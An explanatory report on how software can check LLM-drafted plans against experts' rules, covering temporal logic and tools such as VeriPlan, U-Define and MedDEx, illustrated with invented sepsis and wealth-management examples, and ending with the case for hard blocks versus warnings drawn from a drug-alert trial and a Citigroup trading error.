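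| "stay within a $3500 budget" | Adding up costs |
| "at least one faculty speaker" | Counting |
| "the event must include food and beverage" | Looking for items in the plan |
| "permits take one month to be approved" | A clock |
| "the event must be held during commencement week" | A calendar |

Lee and colleagues think the mismatch caused failed checks and probably lowered the experts' ratings of the system. Clinicians and finance professionals also deal with budgets and deadlines every day, so a tool that checks only the order of steps would miss much of what they need.

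The line between rules that LTL can and cannot express is less sharp than the table suggests. If the plan labels each speaker as faculty or not, "at least one faculty speaker" is F faculty-speaks. LTL can also count days if each step in the list stands for one day, though "within 30 days" then takes 30 nested uses of X. In practice, plans list actions rather than days, and software needs other methods for the rules that LTL cannot express for such plans.

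Arithmetic checks are the simplest. Software adds up the costs, doses or holdings in the plan and compares the total with the limit. This works only if the plan states the amounts, so the expert may also need to require a price for every purchase.

A Simple Temporal Network (STN) represents each event as a point in time and each timing rule as a limit on the gap between two points. For example, "Permits take one month" becomes t(approval) − t(application) ≥ 30 days. Adding a fixed point, such as midnight on 1 January, allows an STN to represent calendar rules too. Commencement week then becomes a range of distances from that point.

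The permit example shows why order and time need to be considered together. The plan "apply on Monday, receive approval on Tuesday, start work on Wednesday" satisfies the rule that work must wait for the permit, but no builder could carry it out because approval takes a month. The expert has to supply that fact about the permit office along with her rules.

Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) adds time limits to LTL's symbols. For example, G(recognise → F[0,60] antibiotic) requires an antibiotic within 60 minutes each time someone recognises septic shock. MTL suits rules that apply every time an event occurs, while an STN suits a plan with a fixed set of events whose times are still open. An ordinary STN can't express an "either/or" rule, and neither method adds up amounts of money, so a tool for professionals would need several kinds of check.

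### A plan for suspected sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection, and in septic shock the circulation fails as well. Doctors treat both with antibiotics and fluids. They also take blood cultures, which are blood samples in which a laboratory tries to grow the microbe so that doctors can choose the right drug.

Cultures are more likely to detect an infection if they are taken before antibiotics. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline for adults, cites a study of 325 emergency patients. Cultures were positive in 31.4% of the patients before antibiotics and in 19.4% when repeated a median of 70 minutes after treatment began. The guideline therefore recommends taking cultures as soon as possible and "ideally" before antibiotics, but says they should not delay treatment, particularly in patients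 with low blood pressure.

Suppose that a doctor recognises probable septic shock at 14:00 in a man who weighs 70 kg and has a severe penicillin allergy. An LLM drafts this plan:

1. 14:00: Start 1,000 mL of intravenous fluid and order piperacillin–tazobactam, an antibiotic.
2. 14:25: Receive the antibiotic at the bedside.
3. 15:10: Draw blood cultures.
4. 15:15: Give the antibiotic.
5. 16:00: Give another 500 mL of fluid.

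The guideline sets no limit in minutes on how long cultures may delay the drug, so the hospital has to choose one. In this invented example, the limit is 15 minutes.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures before the antibiotic | Guideline | Satisfied |
| Antibiotic within 60 minutes of recognition | Guideline | Broken: 75 minutes |
| Cultures hold up a ready antibiotic for at most 15 minutes | Hospital | Broken: 50 minutes |
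| No penicillins | Patient's record | Broken: piperacillin is a penicillin |
| At least 30 mL of fluid per kg within three hours, here 2,100 mL | Guideline | Broken: 600 mL short |

This dangerous plan satisfies only the order rule. If that were the only rule, the plan would pass, and so would a plan that waited until the next morning for the cultures. A plan with no antibiotic would also pass, because G ¬antibiotic is one of the two ways to satisfy the rule. The deadline alone isn't enough, since a plan could meet it by leaving out the cultures. The physician needs the order rule, the two time limits and a requirement that both steps take place.

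Software can find the allergy violation only if it classifies piperacillin as a penicillin, because searching the plan for the word "penicillin" would find nothing. The guideline doesn't help here, since Prescott and colleagues leave the choice of drug to other guidelines.

In a better plan, clinicians order an antibiotic outside the penicillin family at 14:00, draw the cultures while the pharmacy prepares the drug, give it when it arrives at 14:25, and give the remaining 1,100 mL of fluid before 17:00.

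The one-hour limit also depends on the diagnosis. It applies to patients who may be in septic shock and to those with probable or definite sepsis without shock. For patients without shock whose sepsis is only possible, the guideline suggests a rapid investigation, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely in a patient without shock, it suggests holding back antibiotics and watching the patient. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10–30% of patients first treated for sepsis turn out to have no bacterial infection, so many people would get drugs they don't need if the one-hour rule applied to everyone.

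The wording of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) helps an expert decide how strict to make a rule. "We recommend" marks a strong recommendation, which suits almost every patient. "We suggest" marks a conditional one, which Prescott and colleagues consider less suitable for rigid enforcement. The advice on 30 mL/kg of fluid is conditional, so a shortfall is a reason to ask the physician rather than reject the plan. The guidelines also strongly recommend against starch solutions, with high-certainty evidence, so "never use starch solutions" would be a natural rule.

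The same list contains a rule about the order of treatments that has an exception. For low blood pressure, it suggests giving fluid first, then vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) if the fluid isn't enough. But in unstable shock, a doctor may need to give both at once. A strict rule of "fluid before vasopressors" would block that treatment for some of the sickest patients.

### A plan for a set of trades

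The second invented example is a taxable account in the United States, worth $10 million. On 3 March Ana, a wealth manager, uses an LLM to draft this plan:

1. 3 March: Ana prepares the orders.
2. 3 March: Ana approves the orders.
3. 3 March: Sell all 4,000 shares of Alder at $50. The client bought them at $65.
4. 10 March: Buy $200,000 of Birch. The account already holds $350,000.
5. 10 March: Buy $100,000 of Cedar.
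6. 24 March: Buy back 4,000 shares of Alder, at about $48.

The person who prepares trade orders can't approve them. Nobody may trade in a company on the firm's restricted list, which typically names companies the firm has confidential information about. No shareholding may exceed 5% of the account after a purchase.

The fourth is the wash-sale rule in US tax law. Investors can set losses against gains, so a client might sell shares at a loss to cut her tax bill and immediately buy them back. The law disallows the loss if she buys the same or substantially identical shares within 30 days before or after the sale, a window of 61 days including the day of the sale.

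| Rule | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Ana prepares, Ana approves | Broken |
| Restricted list | Cedar joins the list on 5 March | Satisfied on 3 March, broken on 10 March |
| Position limit of 5% | ($350,000 + $200,000) / $10 million = 5.5% | Broken by $50,000 |
| Wash-sale window | 24 March is 21 days after the sale | Broken: no deduction yet for the $60,000 loss |

The Cedar purchase shows that one check isn't always enough. It was acceptable when Ana drafted the plan, and only a second check on the day of the trade would stop it. Compliance with the position limit can also change from day to day. If the account holds exactly 5% in Birch and the share price rises while the rest of the account stays flat, the holding exceeds 5% without a trade. The firm has to decide whether its limit applies only to purchases or also requires someone to sell when a holding grows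 past it.

The wash-sale check needs information from outside the plan. If the client bought Alder shares in February, even by reinvesting a dividend, that purchase can fall inside the window. Purchases in her other accounts count too. Software that checks only the six steps would find the purchase on 24 March but not the February purchase or those in other accounts.

The wash-sale rule restricts purchases both before and after a sale. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* includes a template for this kind of rule, which says that if a happens, no matching b may happen within a given interval before or after it. Here, a is a sale at a loss, b is a purchase of the same shares, and the interval is 30 days. An ordinary STN can't express the rule, because the purchase may come either more than 30 days before the sale or more than 30 days after it.

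The corrected plan has a colleague approve the orders, reduces the purchase of Birch to $150,000, removes Cedar, and moves the purchase of Alder to 3 April or later.

The four rules differ in what happens when someone breaks them. Trading on confidential information can be a crime, but a wash sale is legal, and the client doesn't lose the deduction for good. She adds the disallowed $15 per share to the cost of the new shares, so for tax purposes she paid $63 for each instead of $48, and her taxable gain will be smaller when she sells them. A manager who expects Alder to rise in March could reasonably accept a wash sale.

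### When two sensible rules conflict

*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* defines a Declare specification as a set of rules joined by "and". A plan must satisfy all of them, and no rule outranks another. If two rules can't both hold, no plan can satisfy the specification.

Suppose the nurses can't find a usable vein in the sepsis patient's arm, and the earliest they can draw cultures is 15:10, 70 minutes after recognition. An antibiotic given after the cultures would miss the 60-minute deadline, so no plan can satisfy both rules.

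The rules are compatible on most days and conflict only when drawing the cultures takes more than an hour, so nobody would find the conflict by reading them. An STN can detect it by adding up the time limits, but the sum doesn't show which rule to relax, because that depends on whether a less informative culture or a later antibiotic does more harm.

For a patient in shock, the guideline gives the antibiotic priority over the cultures. The physician can build this priority into the order rule, so that cultures come first unless the antibiotic has been ready for 15 minutes. In a stable patient with only possible sepsis, the limit is three hours, so the cultures can still come first even with the same 70-minute delay.

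Firms' rules can conflict in the same way. Suppose that the investment firm also requires managers to sell down any holding that grows beyond 5%, and that Cedar reaches 6% of another client's account while it is on the restricted list. The manager then has to break one of the two rules. A compliance officer would probably put the restricted list first, because the firm can accept the risk of an oversized holding for a few weeks. But the model can't infer this from the two rules, and a firm that has promised its client a strict limit on position size might seek legal advice before deciding.

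If rules have no priorities, software may rank plans by how many rules they break. U-Define, for example, first shows users the plans that break the fewest hard rules. Suppose one sepsis plan breaks only the allergy rule, while another draws the cultures late and gives too little fluid. If all three are hard rules, U-Define would put the plan that breaks the allergy rule first, even though an allergic reaction could kill the patient. Lee and colleagues suggest that future systems let users rank rules as high, medium or low priority, which would help here, but they haven't tested it.

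A plan can fail even when the rules don't conflict. In VeriPlan's hospital example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. The hospital's safety protocol requires her to escort them one at a time, and relative 3 can't be left alone with relative 2 or relative 4. The user makes every rule strict, and the first few plans fail. The user then relaxes one rule, reasoning that the counsellor might escort two people at once.

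The user gave up a safety rule because the model hadn't found a plan that followed it, although one existed. The problem is the old puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, which can be solved if the counsellor may bring someone back. He takes relative 3 across, returns alone, takes relative 2 across, and brings relative 3 back. He then takes relative 4 across, returns alone, and takes relative 3 across again. This takes seven trips and breaks no rule.

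## How can software check a plan against an expert's rules?

Experts write their rules in English, and LLMs write their plans in English, but software that tests formulas can't process English. VeriPlan and its successor, U-Define, therefore use language models to translate the rules and plans, and a conventional program to run the test.

### VeriPlan: templates and sliders

A VeriPlan user types one message containing the request and the rules. GPT-4 drafts a plan from the message and picks out the rules. It sorts each rule into a type, such as sequential order or a fixed time, and fills in that type's template to get a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). It then translates each formula back into English, and the user ticks the rules that GPT-4 got right. VeriPlan drops the others.

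With templates, the model only has to choose a pattern and fill in names, but a flaw in a template affects every rule that uses it. For "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM", Lee and colleagues give the formula G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty. F means "now or later", so a party on Thursday satisfies the formula. If a hospital used the same pattern for "give the antibiotic at 14:25", a plan to give it at midnight would pass.

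The user then sets the strictness of each rule with a slider. At 100%, VeriPlan rejects any plan that breaks the rule. Below that, a violation only produces a warning, and the software may miss it because it checks only a sample of the rules. The lower a rule's setting, the less likely the sample is to include it. Lee and colleagues don't give the exact odds. If 50% meant that the software checked a rule half the time, a plan that broke only that rule would pass the first check half the time without a warning. Users who lower the slider probably expect a milder response to a violation, and may not realise that they are also less likely to be warned about it.

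If the check finds a violation, VeriPlan reports the broken rules to the user and to GPT-4, which tries again. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, the user has to change the rules or their strictness.

### U-Define, step by step

In U-Define, users type each rule separately and mark it as hard or soft, instead of using templates and sliders. Lee and colleagues made this change partly because VeriPlan's users couldn't tell what the percentages did. Suppose a physician used U-Define for the draft discharge plan described earlier, in which the prescriptions went out before the pharmacist had checked the medication list.

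1. She types "the pharmacist checks the list before any prescription goes out" and marks the rule as hard.
2. LLaMA 7B, a small language model that Lee and colleagues trained further on English sentences paired with formulas, writes the rule in LTL as ¬send U check.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the formula in the notation of PRISM, the program that will run the test. The software translates the result back into English, and she either accepts it or deletes the rule and types it again.
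4. She asks for a discharge plan, and GPT-4 writes three.
5. GPT-4 converts each plan into PRISM's modelling language, which describes the plan as a series of states.
6. The software tests each plan against the hard rules and lists the ones it breaks.
7. GPT-4 gives each plan one to five stars for the soft rules, such as a preference for morning appointments, and explains the rating.
8. She picks a plan and asks for changes or edits the rules. GPT-4 receives the earlier plan and the list of broken rules, writes a revised plan, and U-Define checks it again.

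Only step 6 works without a language model. In step 7, the same model that wrote the plan rates it with stars, based only on the soft rules. One user was puzzled when a plan that broke some hard rules received five stars.

### What the model checker does

Step 6 uses model checking, which automatically tests whether a formal description of a plan satisfies a formal rule. The description specifies what is true in each state and which states can follow it. The model checker goes through every sequence of states that the description allows and looks for one that breaks the rule.

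A plan that is a single list of steps has only one course to check. The draft discharge plan fails because, after step 2, the prescriptions have gone out and nobody has checked the list. A careful reader would find that too, so model checking is more useful when a plan branches.

Suppose that an LLM writes this plan for paying an invoice:

1. Match the invoice to an order and a delivery.
2. If it is urgent, release the money now and complete the other checks afterwards.
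3. Otherwise, phone the supplier if its bank details have changed, get a second approval if the amount exceeds €10,000, and then release the money.

An invoice can be urgent or not, come with changed bank details or not, and exceed €10,000 or not, which makes eight cases. The plan breaks the rule that the phone call comes before the release in two of them, when the invoice is urgent and the bank details have changed, whatever the amount. An accountant who reads the plan with an ordinary invoice in mind would see nothing wrong, but a fraudster might send an urgent invoice with new bank details. Ten such conditions would make 1,024 cases, too many for a person to trace but few for a computer.

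The test covers all the cases that the description allows, and only those. If nobody mentioned that a supplier can have two bank accounts, the software won't check that case.

Checking a plan also takes time. A check in U-Define took about three minutes, even though the plans in its component tests had only 16 to 21 steps. That delay hardly matters for a weekly payment run. But a doctor with an hour to treat septic shock would lose about nine minutes to three rounds of checking, so a hospital would do better to check its standard sepsis plans in advance.

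### Where errors enter

A model checker can correctly check a plan against a formula that doesn't match the expert's rule. In U-Define's tests, one rule was "At least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process." The correct formula is F(cooking_active ∧ snack_given), which requires the cook to get a snack at some point while someone is cooking. The language model wrote F(snack_given), which requires only that the cook gets a snack at some point.

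This invented plan shows the difference:

| Step | Is anyone cooking? | Does the cook get a snack? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the food | No | No |
| Give the cook a snack | No | Yes |
| Cook the meal | Yes | No |
| Serve it | No | No |

No row has "yes" in both columns, so the plan breaks the user's rule. It still passes because the model's formula requires a "yes" only in the last column. In a hospital, the rule might be to measure a patient's blood pressure during a transfusion. If the translation omitted "during the transfusion" in the same way, a plan with one measurement an hour beforehand would pass.

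Lee and colleagues tested rule translation and plan conversion separately. For translation, they wrote their own formula for each of 36 hard rules that participants had typed for a holiday, a wedding and a dinner party, then compared the model's text with theirs. The average similarity was 83.12%. For plan conversion, they used three plans with 55 steps in total, and the average similarity was 97.4%.

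Lee and colleagues based these figures on edit distance, the number of characters it takes to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They look like accuracy rates but aren't, and the table shows how poorly edit distance measures similarity in meaning. The first example is invented and the other two come from U-Define's tests. The percentages, calculated for this report, are one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text.

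| Intended text | Translated text | Similarity | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| G !penicillin | G penicillin | 92% | Requires penicillin at every step instead of forbidding it |
| F(cooking_active & snack_given) | F(snack_given) | 45% | Accepts a snack before the cooking starts |
| pack_long_sleeve_shirts | pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces | 46% | None, if the plan uses the same name |

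The most dangerous error gets the highest score because it changes only one character, so the true share of correct rules could be higher or lower than 83.12%. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 formulas had the intended meaning, but they do describe the errors. Four formulas lost an "and" or an "or", and most of the other errors were in the names of steps. They found no errors in F, G or U, the symbols that express time and order. That is encouraging for order rules, though a model that got these symbols wrong in 8% of rules would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no such errors in 36 rules.

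An error in a name can be harmless, as with the shirts, but only if the rule and the plan use the same name. Suppose the physician forbids the diuretic that the ward stopped. The formula calls the step give_diuretic, while the converted plan calls it give_furosemide, after the particular drug. The model checker treats these as two unrelated steps. It may stop with an error message, but if it treats a name missing from the plan as a step that never happens, it will pass a plan that includes the forbidden drug. If the rule required the step instead, the same mismatch would cause a false alarm. Lee and colleagues suggest making the rule translator choose from the names in the converted plan. They estimate that correcting 13 wrong names would have raised the similarity to 94.32%.

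Plan conversion can go wrong in the same way. GPT-4 recorded a dinner plan's step of dicing tomatoes and basil as mixing instead of chopping. If it recorded "notify the supplier" as "phone the supplier", a payment plan would satisfy the rule about the phone call even though nobody would make the call.

The translation back into English can help the user catch an error in a rule. If the screen shows "the cook gets a snack at some point", an attentive user will notice that "during cooking" is missing. This works only if the English reflects the formula and not the user's original sentence, which a language model could easily repeat if it is given both. The translation also can't reveal a difference in what a word means. An expert in university administration typed "one year" to mean an academic year of nine months, but U-Define interpreted it as twelve, and a back-translation containing "one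 year" would have looked right to her.

As Lee and colleagues describe it, U-Define asks users to confirm the translated rules but not the converted plan. Errors did affect some users, who reported that the check had missed violations in plans that broke several hard rules.

### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves that the formal plan meets the formal rules. The discharge plan is safe only if those formulas also express what the physician meant and her rules cover what could harm this patient. The formal plan must also match the one she reads, the patient's record must be correct, and the staff or the agent must follow the plan.

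Each rule an expert adds lets the software check more of the plan, but the rule may also be mistranslated. Suppose that each rule has a 95% chance of being translated correctly and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole set is correct is then about 60% with ten rules and about 21% with 30. The expert is still better off with the extra rules, as long as she doesn't assume that a plan follows all 30 if it passes the check.

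If the software reports a violation that isn't there, the expert can look at the plan and see that it is fine. She is less likely to notice when the software passes a plan that breaks a rule, because nothing prompts her to look. One precaution is to run a deliberately bad plan through the entire system, including both translations, and see whether it fails. This takes a few minutes per rule, and a firm that uses the same rules every week would need to repeat it only when the rules or the software change.

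Lee and colleagues also propose telling users what the software did not prove. If a rule is partly about order and partly about cost, the system would check the order formally and label the cost check as less reliable. U-Define doesn't do this yet, and experts using it typed many rules that LTL couldn't handle.

### Outside critics and solvers

U-Define has one formal checker, for rules about time and order, while LLM-Modulo, a framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, allows several. As Lee and colleagues describe LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan, specialised critics evaluate it using planning algorithms and formal descriptions of the field, and the model revises the plan using their feedback.

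Separate critics would suit the mixture of rules that professionals need. For the set of trades discussed earlier, one critic could check each company against the restricted list, another could calculate each holding as a share of the account, and a third could count the days between a sale and a purchase. An ordinary developer could write and test each critic as a short program.

But critics only reject plans, and the language model still has to find an acceptable one. It may fix one violation and cause another. If a critic reports that the purchase of Birch is $50,000 over the position limit, the model might put the $50,000 into Cedar, which is on the restricted list. A critic would catch that in the next round, but the process may never produce an acceptable plan, and repeated failures don't show that none exists.

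Software can also apply the rules while the plan is being written. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) turns each rule into a test that every proposed action must pass before the search can continue from it. A final check deletes any remaining actions that break a rule. It doesn't replace them, so the plan can be incomplete, and the method leaves the repair to other software or to people. In the sepsis plan, deleting the penicillin would satisfy the allergy rule but leave the patient without an antibiotic.

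A solver avoids this problem by building the whole plan itself. In *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025), the language model only translates. It first breaks the user's rule into smaller, more explicit ones and explains its choices, so the user can correct a misunderstanding early. It then writes them in PDDL3, a formal language for planning problems, and software checks the syntax. A different language model translates the result back into English, which reduces the risk of one model repeating its own misreading. A conventional planner then looks for a plan that satisfies every active rule, and the user watches an animation of it.

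Unlike an LLM, the solver can't produce a plan that breaks a rule it has been given. But like the older planning programs, it needs a formal description of the field, and the user's rules can mention only what that description contains. If the description doesn't include who approved a payment, the user can't add a rule that the preparer and the approver must be different people. Favier and colleagues also warn that extra rules can make a problem harder to solve or leave it with no solution. They report no figures for how often the translation is correct.

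*A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, by Horn and Gnad, describes a similar system, PlanCopilot, which lets users ask about all the plans up to a chosen length. Users can forbid an action, require one, or find out which choice would rule out the most alternatives. In one example with five blocks, requiring a particular block to go onto another at step 8 left only one possible plan. An expert could use such an answer to see how many plans a rule would eliminate before she adopts it.

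The solver can also report that no plan of that length satisfies the rules. In VeriPlan's hospital example, the user gave up a safety rule after a few failed plans. A solver would have helped by finding the seven-trip solution. If limited to six trips, it would have reported that no solution existed, which is true only within that limit, so the user needs to know the limit.

Ten people, all new to planning software, tried PlanCopilot on twelve block-stacking tasks. With its English interface, they solved all twelve and took 16 minutes. When they had to type the solver's own commands, they solved an average of 9.5 and took 45 minutes. The study shows that the English interface helps, but it doesn't show how much the solver improves correctness, because Horn and Gnad didn't test a language model without the solver.

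Some errors remained in the translation. The model, GPT-5.4, once reported a number that didn't match the solver's output. When one participant switched to German, the model confused removing a requirement with forbidding an action. In a hospital, the same mistake would turn "this patient no longer needs the scan" into "this patient must not have the scan", and the solver would produce a plan without the scan.

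### Rules that choose the guideline first

A hospital could also apply its rules before the model writes anything. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MedDEx, which does this with treatment guidelines. The paper's most detailed tests use 1,000 real lung cancer cases, each with the plan the patient's own clinician wrote.

A language model first reads the patient's record and fills in a form that allows only certain values. Ordinary code then works out the stage of the cancer, which has three parts: the size and extent of the tumour (T), spread to the lymph nodes (N), and spread to distant parts of the body (M). The code goes through nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits. Finally, the language model writes a plan using only the guideline for that scenario.

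Surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour from one patient, who had cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes and a mutation in the EGFR gene. The code calculated the stage as T1b N1 M0. The cancer hadn't spread to distant parts of the body and surgery was complete, so the code selected the guideline for treatment after surgery. Like the clinician, the model then recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation. Another system missed the affected lymph node and got the stage wrong.

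Lu and colleagues tested whether a better prompt could replace the code. They gave a model and the code the same patient data and the correct stage, and each chose one of the nine scenarios. The model matched the clinician's plan in 38.3% of cases when the prompt only listed the scenarios, and in 59.5% when it contained the selection rules word for word. The code matched the plan in 79.9%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't improve its results. Most of the gap between the code and the best prompt came from patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, where the code matched the plan in 86.8% of cases and the best prompt in 52.1%. For the other patients, the code was about four points ahead.

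So the model was given the right rules and still misapplied them, as models did with the block puzzles in CoPE. But fixed rules also fail when their inputs are poor. Lu and colleagues kept the selection code the same and gradually removed the steps that prepare its inputs. Agreement on the scenario fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when the code worked from a free-text summary and a stage the model had guessed.

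They also removed parts of the full system one at a time. The table shows how the scores changed, in points out of 100. The last two columns measure agreement with the clinician's treatment plan, first when the system receives the correct stage and then when it has to find the stage itself.

| Version | Exact stage | Plan, stage supplied | Plan, from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MedDEx | 26.9 | 65.5 | 57.6 |
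| The model chooses the scenario | – | −4.7 | −3.2 |
| The model works out the stage | −18.8 | 0 | −1.3 |
| The model receives all nine guidelines | 0 | −15.7 | −12.7 |

Agreement with the clinician's plan fell most when the model received all nine guidelines. It fell much less when the model chose a single guideline itself, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping irrelevant guidelines out of the prompt. The code for staging greatly affected the stage but had little effect on the plan, probably because many staging errors don't change which scenario applies.

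Even the full system got all three parts of the stage right in only about a quarter of cases. The code applied the staging rules consistently, but the language model had to find the tumour size and the affected lymph nodes in the record. The version Lu and colleagues tested also filled some gaps in the record with default values, where a safer system might stop and request the missing information.

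These results come from small models with seven or eight billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the code for the rules. Lu and colleagues checked that code themselves, without independent clinical validation, and didn't test whether the stronger models would choose the scenario as well as the code does. Agreement with one clinician's plan is an imperfect standard, because a clinician may have good reasons to depart from a guideline.

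MedDEx and U-Define solve different problems, and a hospital could use both. MedDEx gives the model the right guideline but doesn't check what the model writes. The plan could still include a drug the patient is allergic to, and a formal check of the finished plan might catch that.

### Dose limits in radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, experts already guide planning software with numerical limits. A physician states how much radiation the tumour should get and how much the nearby organs can tolerate. A planner enters these as targets in an optimiser, a program that searches for the machine settings with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for each missed target grows with the square of the miss, so exceeding a limit by 4 gray (the unit of dose) adds four times the penalty of exceeding it by 2. The planner looks at the result, adjusts the targets and runs the optimiser again.

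Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, gave the planner's job to a GPT-4.1 agent. It worked in a commercial planning system on the cases of 20 head and neck cancer patients their hospital had already treated. The agent changed the targets, and the optimiser calculated the radiation.

The physicians set hard maximum doses for the spinal cord, brainstem and jaw, which in one case were 45, 25 and 70 gray. They set flexible goals for the median dose to the salivary glands, mouth and throat, and for one part of the throat the physician wrote only "minimize". The optimiser turns every target into a penalty that it can trade against the others, so the agent had to enforce the hard limits.

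In that case, the agent lowered the jaw's target dose to 58 gray to bring the actual dose below 70. The dose levelled off at around 70 while the penalty rose sharply. The agent concluded that lowering the dose further could leave parts of the tumour with too little radiation, and relaxed the target. A human planner might well have done the same, but a physician who had set 70 gray as a hard limit would want to know how close the plan had come to it.

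The table shows average doses in gray for the 20 patients.

| | Human planners | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose anywhere | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Spinal cord with a 5 mm margin, maximum | 44.9 | 44.5 |
| Brainstem, maximum | 22.1 | 24.6 |
| Jaw, maximum | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Left salivary gland, median | 22.7 | 19.2 |
| Pharynx (throat), median | 47.5 | 39.9 |

The agent's plans were broadly as good as the human ones, with lower doses to most organs and a higher dose to the brainstem. Averages don't show how many of the 20 plans met each hard limit, and the average jaw dose was above 70 gray in both groups. The agent also needed instructions on how the optimiser behaves, for example that a target usually has to be set lower than the dose the planner wants. Without these instructions, the average maximum dose to the spinal cord rose to 48.9 gray.

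Unlike U-Define, this system doesn't need a language model to convert the plan before checking it. The plan already consists of machine settings, from which the software calculates the dose to each organ, so the physician can check the spinal cord's 45 gray limit against the plan the machine will deliver. Much of finance could work the same way. A payment file lists the payee, account and amount, and a trade order lists the security and quantity. If a firm checks the file that goes to the bank instead of the LLM's description of it, GPT-4 can't mistake one step for another while converting the plan. The firm still has to translate its rules correctly, and a payment file may not record whether anyone phoned the supplier.

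## When should a rule block a plan, and when should it only warn?

When a plan breaks a rule, software can block it, show a warning that the expert may dismiss, or hold it until a second person approves. U-Define's hard and soft labels don't include the third option. Before anyone drafted plans with LLMs, hospitals and trading firms were using blocks and warnings to catch mistakes in prescriptions and orders that people had typed. The two main cases below involved no language model, but they show how people respond to blocks and warnings, and how a block can itself do damage.

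### A block on two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Hospital ordering software warns prescribers about such pairs, but clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they consider unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

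Brian Strom and colleagues tested a stronger measure at two Philadelphia hospitals, in a randomised trial published in 2010. They assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two groups. In the first, the software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop". Certifying was deliberately inconvenient, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* explains that the prescriber had to call the pharmacy. The second group kept the existing practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

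The clinicians triggered 342 alerts in about six months. Strom and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the prescriber didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the block, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 without it (13.5%).

The university's ethics board then stopped the trial because four patients in the first group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reported that none of them came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the other group without it would be unethical.

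Without the block, the first group would probably have had about 26 successes instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 orders, or about 21 for each of the four treatments it delayed. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure. The trial also counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

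The same difficulty affects override rates, which hospitals often use to judge their alerts. In the second group, prescribers reordered the drug after 86.5% of alerts. Some of these overrides may have been justified, since the two hospitals still give both drugs to about 300 patients a year, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Suppose a warning appears on 100 plans and clinicians override it 90 times. They may have been right every time if 90 of the plans were sound, but if only ten were sound, they let through at least 80 bad plans. A hospital can tell these cases apart only if someone reviews a sample of the overrides and judges whether each was appropriate.

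Alerts can be wrong when a patient's data are incomplete. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* tested alerts for newer anticoagulants in 2022 and 2023 and found that 16 of 243 (6.6%) were false for this reason. A false block stops a patient's treatment until somebody lifts it, while a clinician can dismiss a false warning in a second.

### A $58 million sale that became $444 billion

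On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business set out to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for weak controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

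The order form had separate fields for the value of the sale and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 per unit, this created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the total value. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

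At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings the trader could dismiss. The warning about the total size of the sale was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because market data were missing. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. A second pop-up showed that about $196 billion remained after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

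| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order form stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold, from nearly all the orders that reached the market algorithm | – | $1.4 billion |

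An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The trader saw an unexpected position in another system at 09:07 and cancelled the sale at 09:10, before anyone else had raised the alarm. Citigroup lost $48 million. One monitoring team was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

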